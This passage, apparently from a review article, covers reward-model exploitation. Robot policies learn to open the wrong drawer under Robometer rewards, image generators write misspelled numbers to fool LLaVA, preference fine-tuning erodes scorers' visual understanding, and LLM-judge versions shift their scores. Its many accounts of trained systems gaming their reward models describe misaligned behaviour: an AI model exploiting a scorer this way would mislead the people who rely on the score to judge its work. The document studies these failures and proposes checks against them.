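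A real update also changes the order of some rollouts, and then no threshold reproduces all the old decisions. Engineers have to choose a new threshold using labelled rollouts from their own robot, including plenty of failures. A sample like Guo and colleagues', with 18 failures, is too small to rule out a serious error rate. Even if a threshold rejected all 18, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 failures with no false positives.

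## A robot that learns to open the wrong drawer

Even a large set of labelled failures can give a false picture of a reward model if most of the failures are easy to recognise. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that built HIL-SERL) describes a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training against a frozen reward model made the robot succeed more often, but it also made it pull open the upper drawer more often. Neither of the two checks that engineers usually rely on revealed the problem.

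### Success and failure rise together

The policy first learned from demonstrations in a simulator. A rollout counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer started partly open. If the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the rollout was a wrong-object failure, meaning the robot had done the requested action on another object. The remaining rollouts were "other failures", usually attempts that achieved very little. These labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward model never received.

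Robometer scored eight frames of each rollout against the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its success probability at the last frame was the reward. Each training run used 5,040 rollouts. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same starting policy on a ground-truth reward, which was how far the middle drawer was open. They tested every policy from the same 512 random starts. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of them and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent.

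| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes rose in every run with Robometer or RoboReward. The small rise under the ground-truth reward is within the margin of error. Robometer produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures than the ground-truth reward (95 per cent interval 5.4 to 13.0). A rollout that opens both drawers counts as a success, so the researchers also counted every rollout in which the upper drawer moved more than 20 mm. The share of such rollouts rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and 5.0 with the ground-truth reward.

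The extra wrong-drawer failures mostly replaced attempts that had achieved little. In a second study, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared rollouts from the same starts before and after five Robometer runs. Of the rollouts that had previously failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

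The researchers then ran the simulator-trained policies on a real Franka arm without further training. Each trained condition combined three training runs, with 40 trials per run.

| Policy | Successes in 120 trials | Wrong-drawer failures in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 13 | 10 |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 | 29 |
| Trained on ground truth | 24 | 12 |

The rate of wrong-drawer failures differs by 14.2 percentage points between the two rewards. The interval is wide, from 4.2 to 25.0, but it excludes zero, which was the criterion the researchers set before the first trial.

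### Why the usual checks passed

The first usual check is whether the reward model separates successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect reward model gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 across all failures but 0.539, hardly better than chance, against wrong-drawer failures alone.

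The overall figure is an average over all pairs of a success and a failure. Let λ be the share of failures that are wrong-drawer failures. Then

AUROC (all) = λ × AUROC (wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (other).

The 512 rollouts contained 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, so λ is 0.17. Successes beat other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, and

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

If Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The second study's results were close to this, with an AUROC of 0.372 against wrong-drawer failures and 0.813 overall. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts in that study, 13 were wrong-drawer failures.

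The other usual check, whether the robot succeeds more often after training, also passed. Only a separate count of wrong-drawer failures would have revealed the problem.

Luo and colleagues traced the error by scoring stored rollouts again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every kind of rollout scored close to zero. With "open the top drawer", rollouts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, while those that opened the top drawer averaged only 0.602. Robometer evidently distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, though by a small margin.

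Robometer's training data probably explain this. It learned to reject mismatched videos taken from other tasks, and few of these may have shown the same action on a neighbouring object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples. Johannsmeier and Narang's classifier had them for its own task, since its negative examples included parts touching the wrong slot.

Robometer had done well in an earlier comparison that also involved wrong objects. Liang and colleagues, who built it, trained a real robot arm that started with a 20 per cent success rate. The arm reached 85 per cent with Robometer as the reward and 55 per cent with RoboReward's 4B model, over 20 trials each. On a two-stage task, it reached 70 per cent with Robometer and 20 per cent with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the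 error. The policy trained with Robometer learned to avoid such mistakes.

A broad benchmark would not have revealed the drawer problem either. The November 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on real-robot videos. Robometer was among those that seldom gave failed attempts a score typical of success, even when the failure involved the wrong object or destination. Engineers therefore have to test a reward model on the failures of the policy they intend to train.

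### Which behaviours become more frequent

A short calculation shows why both outcomes grew. Let π₀ be the starting policy and suppose training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where E[r] is the average reward of π's rollouts, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The solution is well known, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives it for language models. Define a new policy that produces each rollout τ with probability

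π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As the short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows, substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. The best policy therefore reproduces the starting policy's rollouts, each reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

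When the penalty is strong, β is large and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome that had share p₀ and mean reward r̄_c then gets a new share of about

p₀ × [1 + (r̄_c − r̄) / β],

where r̄ is the mean reward of all rollouts. Under weak optimisation, an outcome grows if its mean reward is above the overall mean. The table applies the formula to the drawer task with β = 2. The mean for other failures follows from the other figures.

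| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward | Difference from overall mean (0.32) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | 19.9% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 64.0% |

Attempts that open the wrong drawer score slightly below successes but far above attempts that achieve little. Training therefore makes them more common at the expense of the attempts that achieve little, even though the reward model ranks the outcomes correctly on average. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found the same condition in language models. Under weak optimisation, a model agrees more often with users' false beliefs if agreeing earns more reward on average than correcting them.

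Luo and colleagues also reweighted the 512 starting rollouts strongly enough to match the increase in reward that training achieved. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, the measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2. The calculation underestimated the rise in wrong-drawer failures, perhaps because reweighting, unlike training, can't create behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

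Averages can also mislead when optimisation is strong, because the highest scores then matter more than the mean. Suppose a tenth of the failures of a certain kind score 1 and the rest score 0.2, for a mean of 0.28, while every other rollout scores 0.4. With β = 1, this kind of failure becomes rarer. With β = 0.1, its average weight is about 40 times that of the other rollouts, because the few high scores dominate the exponential.

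Luo and colleagues found that strong optimisation reduced success in a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that the policy turned into movements. In one run against Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4. A second run with the same algorithm ended almost the same way.

### A prediction made before training

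The researchers tested the rule on a task where a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. When they swapped the target and a near-red decoy, the robot still took about the same share of its stacks from each position. It was therefore stacking the decoy in place of the target, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes.

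Robometer gave higher scores to stacks taken from the second position, whichever cube was there. With the target in the first position and a near-red decoy in the second, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common. Their share rose from 20 to 69 per cent. Training on the ground-truth reward instead eliminated them.

With the two cubes swapped, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52. The researchers predicted no increase in wrong stacks, which fell from 18 per cent to zero. Comparing wrong stacks with the average over all rollouts, 0.34, would have wrongly predicted an increase. Choosing the right comparison requires someone to work out which behaviours the policy can exchange for one another, and that may be much harder when the policy has more than two obvious choices.

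In the third test, the target returned to the first position, but the decoy was near-red in half of the training rollouts and blue in the other half. Robometer was much better at telling a red cube from a blue one than from a near-red one. Because the policy chose the same position for both decoys, the researchers combined the two sets of scores, which together favoured the target's position. Wrong stacks again fell from 18 per cent to zero, even with the near-red decoy. Whether the same reward model did harm therefore depended on what else was in the training scenes.

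### Checking the starting policy's rollouts

Engineers can use the rule to check a proposed reward before training. They record rollouts of the starting policy, label each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward. On the drawer task, if the mean reward for wrong-object failures is higher than the mean for all rollouts, training will probably make those failures more frequent. In stacking, the comparison is with the mean for correct stacks.

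The check used between 120 and 512 rollouts, at most about a tenth of what one training run needs. A simulator can label them automatically, and on a real robot a person can label them by watching the videos. On videos of the real Franka arm before reward training, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so the check would have given a warning there too.

Its predictions were right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. In their restricted drawer experiments with Robometer, the difference between the wrong-drawer mean and the overall mean correlated at 0.80 with the change in wrong-drawer failures. The AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures was a poor substitute, even though it measured the right kind of failure, because it correlated at only 0.10 with that change.

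The check can only warn about failures that somebody thought to label beforehand. It also needs enough examples. If the starting policy makes a certain mistake in 1 per cent of rollouts, a set of 120 rollouts has a 30 per cent chance of containing none. Because the check compares mean scores, it could also miss a type of failure in which a few examples score very high, and strong optimisation would exploit those.

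### Removing the credit for moving the wrong object

Training less does not solve the problem. In the second drawer study, wrong-drawer failures were already rising after a quarter of the training and kept rising at every later checkpoint. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" does not help either, because the difference ranks wrong-drawer failures above most successes.

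A small success classifier trained on 384 labelled rollouts worked better. In six runs it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added little to the classifier. The drawback is that the classifier needs labels, which a learned reward is supposed to make unnecessary.

Luo and colleagues' other repair needs no labels. After each rollout, a program restores the simulator to the moment of each reward frame, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot has pulled the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back in its starting position and the middle drawer still shut, so the rollout gets a low reward. In the drawer task, the average score of wrong-drawer failures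 fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, nearly the same as training on the ground-truth reward. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, the three new runs ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real arm, the policies trained this way succeeded in 22 of 120 trials and opened the wrong drawer in 13, compared with 29 wrong-drawer trials for the policies trained on the original Robometer reward.

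Two controls help explain why the repair works. When the researchers rendered the frames again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures increased as before. They also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. This rule was far too strict, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. Training on it reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

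Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore every object, but the resulting policy can run on a real robot. Re-rendering would also produce misleading frames for a task that requires moving something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box in front of the drawer. The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, plus real-robot trials of the drawer task only. The reward models stayed frozen throughout training.

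### Why a new version needs a new check

No experiment in *CRITICHACK* replaces one version of a reward model with another during a project, so the argument for repeating the check after a version change is inferred from the rule and from evidence in other settings.

The check compares two averages, and a new version of the perception module can change either. Suppose a project uses the re-rendered drawer reward, which passes the check because wrong-drawer failures average 0.19 and all rollouts average 0.27. The other failures must then average about 0.20. Now suppose engineers install a version that recognises these other failures better and lowers their average to 0.05, with all other scores unchanged. The overall average falls to 0.17, below the wrong-drawer average, so the check now predicts that training will make wrong-drawer failures more frequent. The new version is more accurate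 on most failures and no worse on the rest, but it is less safe to train against.

Adding the same amount to every rollout's final score, or doubling every score, can't change the check's result. But doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so the policy will move further from its starting point unless engineers raise the penalty to match. If β was already small, the highest scores may then matter more than the averages that the check compares.

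Experiments with language models give some idea of how much versions can differ. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data tended to disagree on unfamiliar data, and a policy trained on one of them became closely fitted to that model's preferences. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward heads trained on the same data and the same frozen network gave scores that differed by more than a constant shift. Retraining could therefore change how wrong-object failures score relative to other rollouts, even if engineers added no data.

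A closer example with robots compares two different reward models instead of two versions of one. In the restricted stacking experiments, Luo and colleagues also used LIV, which scores the similarity between an image and a sentence. All four LIV runs increased wrong stacks with the blue decoy, and none clearly did with the near-red one. With Robometer, two of five runs increased wrong stacks with the near-red decoy, and none did with the blue one. Switching from one model to the other could have removed a known exploit and introduced a new one on the same task.

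The figures ordinarily released with a retrained reward model would not show how it scores a wrong-object failure relative to the policy's other attempts. For example, the model card *robometer 4b fft so101* describes a version of Robometer fine-tuned on two datasets for a low-cost arm. Its correlation with task progress on the second dataset is 0.90, up from 0.75 for a version fine-tuned only on the first, while its score for ranking policies on the first dataset is 0.94, down from 0.973.

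If the policy has not changed since the last check, engineers only need to score the stored videos with the new version. The existing labels remain valid because they describe what the robot did. If the policy has trained in the meantime, engineers need fresh rollouts and labels, because the mix of outcomes and their average scores may have changed. A policy that has already learned to open the wrong drawer will also produce more of those failures, which training on the new reward could reinforce.

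## Image generators trained on the scores of vision-language models

Luo and colleagues discovered the wrong-drawer problem because they counted those failures separately. Exploits by an image generator are easier to find because the rewarded image is the finished product, and anyone can look at it. Researchers train image generators on scores from the same kinds of vision-language model that score robots, and a recent study used two versions of one scorer to train them.

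### A diffusion model as a policy

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of many steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each step as an action. The state is the text prompt c and the current noisy image x_t, and the action is the slightly cleaner image x_{t−1}. The reward r(x₀, c) comes only after the last step, which produces the finished image x₀.

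The probability of a whole image is impractical to compute, but each step follows a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to calculate. Training changes the generator's weights in the direction

E[r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)],

where the sum covers all the steps and ∇ log p is the change in weights that makes a step more probable. The program first subtracts the average reward for the same prompt. Steps that led to a better image than usual for that prompt therefore become more likely, and steps that led to a worse one become less likely.

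Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce images that matched their prompts. For each image, LLaVA, an open vision-language model, answered the question "what is happening in this image?", and a second program set the reward by measuring how well the answer covered the prompt. The generator got better at prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which it had always failed at before training. Nearly all its images also became more like cartoons, though the prompts didn't specify that style. This may be because LLaVA recognises the content of simple cartoons more easily.

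### Writing the number instead of drawing it

When the prompts asked for a number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One image shows eight turtles below the text "sixx ttutttas". Because LLaVA gave credit for the written number, even misspelled, the generator could earn the reward without learning to draw the right number of animals.

The rule for comparing LLaVA's answer with the prompt may have helped. It looks for the closest match in the answer to each word of the prompt and averages these similarities:

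R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(cᵢ, dⱼ),

where c₁ to cₙ are the words of the prompt and the d's are the words of the answer. The answer "a sign that reads six turtles" contains every word of "six turtles", and the formula doesn't penalise extra words. The reward could therefore be high even if LLaVA correctly described the writing as writing.

A typographic attack fools a vision model with written words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, describes the classic demonstration, in which researchers stuck a handwritten label on an object and CLIP classified the object as whatever the label said. CLIP is the image-text model whose encoder LLaVA also uses. Later work traced this to particular components in the last layers of CLIP's image encoder, which pass information about written text into the embedding of the whole image. *QuISE* (2026) cites related work showing that the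 encoder entangles written and visual concepts, so the word "six" and six objects can have overlapping effects on the embedding. This entanglement is a natural result of training on captioned pictures, since the writing on a shop sign or a book cover often says what the picture shows.

Black and colleagues had no general remedy. They looked through the saved versions of each generator and chose the last one before its images deteriorated. This works if a person can recognise the exploit at a glance, which is harder with thousands of robot videos.

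### How newer scorers respond to written text

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eight vision-language models on 500 generated images that matched their prompts to different degrees. The models scored how well each image matched its prompt, then scored it again after the researchers wrote the prompt across the image. The picture underneath was the same, so a higher score did not reflect a better match. The table shows how much the average score rose for five kinds of image, from the least affected kind to the most affected.

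| Scorer | Rise in average score |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 39–110% |
| GPT-4o | 8–44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 6–13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3–11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4–7% |

The newer models were much less vulnerable than LLaVA, but none was immune. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes reduced the average rise only from 5.8 to 5.3 per cent, and asking it to reason step by step didn't reduce it. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

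Even a small increase in score from writing the requested number in the image can raise the average reward substantially. Suppose an image with the right number of turtles scores 0.90, one with the wrong number scores 0.80, and the written number adds 0.05 to either. If the generator draws the right number of turtles in 20 per cent of its images, adding the text to all of them raises the average reward as much as drawing the right number in 70 per cent would, and is probably much easier to learn.

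Unwanted text also appeared in recent training with a much stronger scorer. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2, a generator with 32 billion parameters. One part of the reward came from a preference model built on Qwen3.6-27B and trained on about 5 million human votes between pairs of images. Another came from Qwen3.6-27B itself, which answered a checklist of questions about whether the image contained what the prompt specified. Training raised the generator's rating in blind human votes from 1,133 to 1,190. But when the researchers examined 205 of the trained generator's failures, they found that it repeatedly added garbled text that nobody had requested, such as meaningless strings on a napkin, and made photographic images when the prompt specified another style.

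This isn't necessarily a typographic attack, because the preference model may have favoured images with text in them. Ban and colleagues don't show that the scorer mistook the text for the requested content. To remedy the faults, they had Qwen3.6-27B look for each one directly. If it found one, the program removed any above-average preference reward for that image, but avoiding the fault earned nothing extra. The trained generator's images then beat the original generator's in 63.5 per cent of comparisons judged by another vision-language model. The figure was 52.6 per cent when avoiding the faults earned a separate reward, and 64.2 per cent without any fault detection. The remedy therefore didn't improve the images overall, although more of its wins came from clean text.

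### Better agreement with people, worse visual understanding

Retraining can also make a scorer easier to exploit. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning a vision-language model on human preferences affects its grasp of image content. Their main test gives the model an image with two descriptions, only one of which is correct, and checks whether the correct one scores higher. The wrong description might put a cup to the left of a plate instead of the right, or give the wrong number of objects. Guessing would be right half the time. They call the average accuracy over eight such tests "visual understanding".

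They also measured preference accuracy, or how often the model gives the higher score to the image people preferred. The main model was Qwen3-2B, and they repeated the comparison with SmolVLM2, a model of similar size but different design.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Preference accuracy | Visual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2B | None | 55.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-2B | Preferences | 66.3% | 78.4% |
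| Qwen3-2B | Preferences and CrossPairs | 66.3% | 85.3% |
| SmolVLM2 | None | 55.7% | 76.1% |
| SmolVLM2 | Preferences | 58.4% | 69.4% |
| SmolVLM2 | Preferences and CrossPairs | 58.8% | 73.6% |

Fine-tuning on preferences alone improved agreement with people but lowered each model's visual understanding score by about 7 points. SmolVLM2's accuracy fell most on two tests of spatial relations, by 16.6 and 13.5 points. It fell by 11.9 points on descriptions that use the same words in a different order to swap the properties of two objects. HPSv3, a widely used reward model trained on more than a million preference pairs, also scores higher than the model it was built from on preference accuracy, by 10.2 points, and lower on visual understanding, by 12.9 points.

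Some of the loss of visual understanding after fine-tuning may come from the new reward head making poor use of information that the network still had. In the Qwen3-2B experiments, the image encoder stayed frozen, so the later layers received the same visual information as before. Su and colleagues also changed how they obtained the score. For the original model they used the probability of the word "yes" when asked whether the image fitted the description, while the fine-tuned model had a new reward head that started from random weights. When they fine-tuned the "yes" probability instead, the model kept much more of its visual understanding, though its preference accuracy was about 2 points lower. The cause of the loss makes little difference to an image generator trained on the score, because the generator is rewarded only for what affects the score.

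### Training on one image with two descriptions

Ordinary preference data contain a shortcut. Write the reward for image x and prompt c as

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c),

where a(x) is the image's average score over all prompts and m(x, c) is the part that depends on how well it matches this one. When people compare images x₁ and x₂ for the same prompt, training adjusts the difference

a(x₁) − a(x₂) + m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c).

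If the preferred image is usually sharper or prettier, the model can identify it in most cases by learning to favor those qualities, without checking whether the image contains what the prompt asks for.

Su and colleagues propose adding CrossPairs, in which one image comes with a correct description c₁ and a wrong one c₂. The difference is then

m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂),

because a(x) cancels. The model can no longer gain anything from how attractive the image is. For the same reason, CrossPairs alone couldn't teach it which images people like, so the researchers mixed 37,444 of them with 119,765 ordinary preference pairs. They made the CrossPairs from existing collections of labelled images by swapping objects' properties, reversing spatial relations and changing counts by one. This required no new human labels. *RoboReward* created some of its robot failures similarly, by keeping a video and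 changing the task.

With CrossPairs, Qwen3-2B recovered nearly all of its visual understanding and SmolVLM2 recovered more than half of what it had lost, with no loss of preference accuracy. Fine-tuning fewer weights helped only slightly, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones didn't help. Training on the same image collections formatted as ordinary questions and answers worked less well than CrossPairs, scoring 82.2 per cent on visual understanding and 65.2 per cent on preferences.

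The tests of visual understanding have the same form as CrossPairs, which could make the method look better than it is. A separate benchmark avoids this problem by using two generated images for each prompt, and people labelled which image matches the prompt better. Adding CrossPairs raised Qwen3-2B's accuracy on this benchmark from 62.4 to 68.0 per cent.

### Choosing images and training the generator

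The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a generator makes n images and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Su and colleagues tested this on prompts that specify objects, colours, positions and numbers. With 50 images per prompt from the generator SD-Turbo, the Qwen3-2B scorer trained with CrossPairs chose a correct image for 64.5 per cent of prompts, compared with 62.4 per cent for the next-best reward model, HPSv3. With another generator, FLUX.1-Schnell, it chose a correct image for 78.1 per cent, compared with 75.7 per cent for the next-best model, CLIP.

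The version trained only on preferences did slightly worse than the version with CrossPairs, though not for every generator and number of images. For SmolVLM2, the version with CrossPairs was ahead at every number of images, and the gap grew as the number increased. With FLUX.1-Schnell, the gap was 0.4 points at 4 images and 1.6 at 50. Choosing from more images is a harder test of the scorer because there are more chances for a wrong image to get a very high score.

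Reinforcement learning produced a much larger difference. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the Qwen3-2B scorer without CrossPairs, the share of correct images fell from about 46 per cent after 10 rounds of training to about 39 per cent after 50. With CrossPairs it reached 61.5 per cent. A second generator, SANA, reached about 56 per cent with CrossPairs and did not improve without them. The two scorers had the same preference accuracy, so an engineer could not have chosen between them on that figure alone. An automatic measure of image attractiveness also gave the same score, 6.42, to both trained versions of Stable Diffusion.

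Su and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning with SmolVLM2, so we don't know whether its smaller loss of visual understanding would do the same damage. Training a reward model on more preference data can still help the generator. Ban and colleagues saved their preference model at several points in its training and used each version to train FLUX.2. The generator's win rate against the original rose from 53.7 per cent with the version trained on about 10,000 votes to 64.2 per cent with the one trained on all of them. But their reward also included the checklist, which tested the image's content separately. With the preference model alone, the win rate was 50.7 per cent, hardly better than no training.

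### Tests that would reveal the loss

Scoring one image against a correct description and a slightly altered one would have revealed the difference between the two Qwen3-2B scorers before any generator was trained on them. For a robot, engineers could run both versions of the scorer on stored videos, first with the right instruction and then with one word changed, as Luo and colleagues did with the middle and top drawers. Preference fine-tuning may weaken a robot's reward model in the same way, although this is an extrapolation. The test takes little effort because it needs no new recordings.

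Testing for other faults requires different pairs of images. To test for typographic attacks, one can add text to an image and check that the score doesn't rise. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of images made for the same prompt, one clean and one with faults such as duplicated limbs or a bent tennis racket. HPS, an earlier relative of HPSv3, scored the clean image higher in only 53 per cent of pairs. Another reward model, UnifiedReward, gave both images the same score in 92 pairs. An accuracy figure that counts each tie as half correct would partly hide this problem.

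Engineers can also score the trained generator's images with reward models it was not trained on, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. If the training reward rises while the other scores fall, the generator is probably exploiting flaws in the reward model it was trained on. If all the scores rise, that is weaker evidence that the images have improved, because reward models can share a weakness. In Su and colleagues' hardest test of how objects and words fit together, CLIP and three popular reward models all scored between 54 and 57 per cent, close to guessing.

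The results for each kind of error should be kept separate. With CrossPairs, Qwen3-2B's average returned almost to its original level, and its accuracy on one counting test rose from 60.4 to 71.7 per cent. On one test of spatial relations, however, accuracy fell from 87.3 per cent in the original model to 78.9 after preference training and 74.5 with CrossPairs. A robot that has to put a cup to the left of a plate might perform worse with the new version, despite the similar average.

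## Replacing one version of a language-model judge with another

Language models grade essays, search results, research papers, images and robot videos, and many training runs use their grades as rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained on such judges reached nearly the highest possible reward. According to a stronger judge, the policies trained on judges that didn't reason before answering had badly exploited those judges. Language-model judges also provide the most direct measurements of a version change, because researchers have scored the same items with successive versions. Nearly all of these studies only compare the scores and don't train a policy on either version.

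### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write the score that version v of a judge gives to item x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v).

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of the item on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, b_v is an offset, and g_v is an increasing function that turns the weighted sum into a score.

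In an origin change, only the offset moves. Every weighted sum shifts by the same amount, so the items keep their order. Undoing the old curve and applying the new one converts any old score s into a new one:

h(s) = g_new(g_old⁻¹(s) − b_old + b_new).

Engineers can therefore calibrate by estimating h from some items that both versions have scored, then using it to convert old scores or thresholds.

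Replacing a judge can change how proposals rank if the new version weights the criteria differently. Suppose the old version adds soundness and novelty, and the new one counts soundness twice. A proposal with soundness 3 and novelty 1 goes from 4 to 7, while one with soundness 1 and novelty 3 goes from 4 to 5. A third, with soundness 1 and novelty 4, goes from 5 to 6, so it used to rank above the first and now ranks below it. Calibration can't fix this because no function of the old score can turn a 4 into both 7 and 5. Engineers have to rescore the items with the new version or keep the old one.

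In a resolution change, the curve becomes almost flat over the range that matters, so nearly every item gets the same score. A constant score contains no information to calibrate, so Zhang and Yang recommend withholding the new version. The criteria and weights are hidden inside the network, so the three classes can only describe patterns in the scores, and a real update often mixes the classes.

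### Three pairs of open models

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open models, which let them hold the exact weights fixed. The judges scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had supplied ratings and lists of defects. The anchor set, a fixed collection of examples with trusted labels that every version scores, contained 48 of these proposals: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The other 300 formed the pool.

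The table gives changes in standard deviations of the scores. The separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors.

| Model pair | Average score, anchors | Average score, pool | Separation, before and after | Top 30% of pool replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
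| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen clearly became more lenient, although many engineers expect newer judges to be stricter. The evidence that Gemma became stricter is only suggestive, because its interval on the pool includes zero and its result on the anchors was no longer significant after correcting for testing eleven outcomes.

Gemma's average score changed little because large changes in opposite directions mostly offset each other. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. This is an order change, and probably an improvement, since the new Gemma's scores agreed with reviewers' soundness ratings better than those of any of the other five judges. Switching to a better judge can still disrupt a project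 whose thresholds and stored scores come from the old one.

The new Mistral gave 93 per cent of the pool the same score. At most 7 per cent of the proposals can have scored higher, so a tie-breaking rule must have chosen more than three-quarters of the top 30 per cent. A completely random choice would replace 70 per cent of the old selection on average, which isn't far above the 59 per cent observed. The old Mistral was erratic too. When it scored the pool a second time, 38 per cent of its own top 30 per cent changed. After allowing for such noise, Zhang and Yang attribute about 14 percentage points of turnover to the version change for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. (These estimates come from a later analysis with somewhat different totals, so they can't simply be subtracted from the figures in the table.)

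The new Mistral failed only in its final scores. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and when asked to list defects without giving a score, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones, which its predecessor had not done. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores, reducing the share of anchors that received the most common score from 90 per cent to between 50 and 73 per cent, depending on the randomness setting. On 48 samples of code, the same version separated correct code from buggy code almost as well as its predecessor, though it was much more lenient, so testing it only on code would not have revealed the problem with its proposal scores.

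### Why giving both versions the same facts did not help

If a newer model scores a proposal differently because it has more information about the subject, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang had another model extract about six neutral facts from each proposal, such as the datasets it planned to use, and added them to the prompts for Qwen and Gemma. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 or more. General statements about the research field, used as a placebo, shrank it by 0.11 to 0.17, so the presence of extra text evidently mattered more than its content.

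A stronger intervention gave both versions a short list of the proposal's actual defects. This narrowed the gap for Qwen but hardly changed it for Gemma, and a replication on Mistral, planned in advance, found no effect. The versions also responded differently to misleading information. When a clean proposal came with another proposal's defects, the old Qwen lowered its score by 0.95 points and the new Qwen by 0.30. Giving both versions more information can't close a gap caused by such differences in response. But the neutral facts matched only about 5 per cent of the defects that reviewers had verified, and the defect lists matched 29 per cent, so a fuller account written by experts might narrow the gap further.

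### An audit with about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose an audit that takes about 200 calls to the judges, before the new version scores anything important. Both versions score the anchors several times, and engineers then check for the three changes in order:

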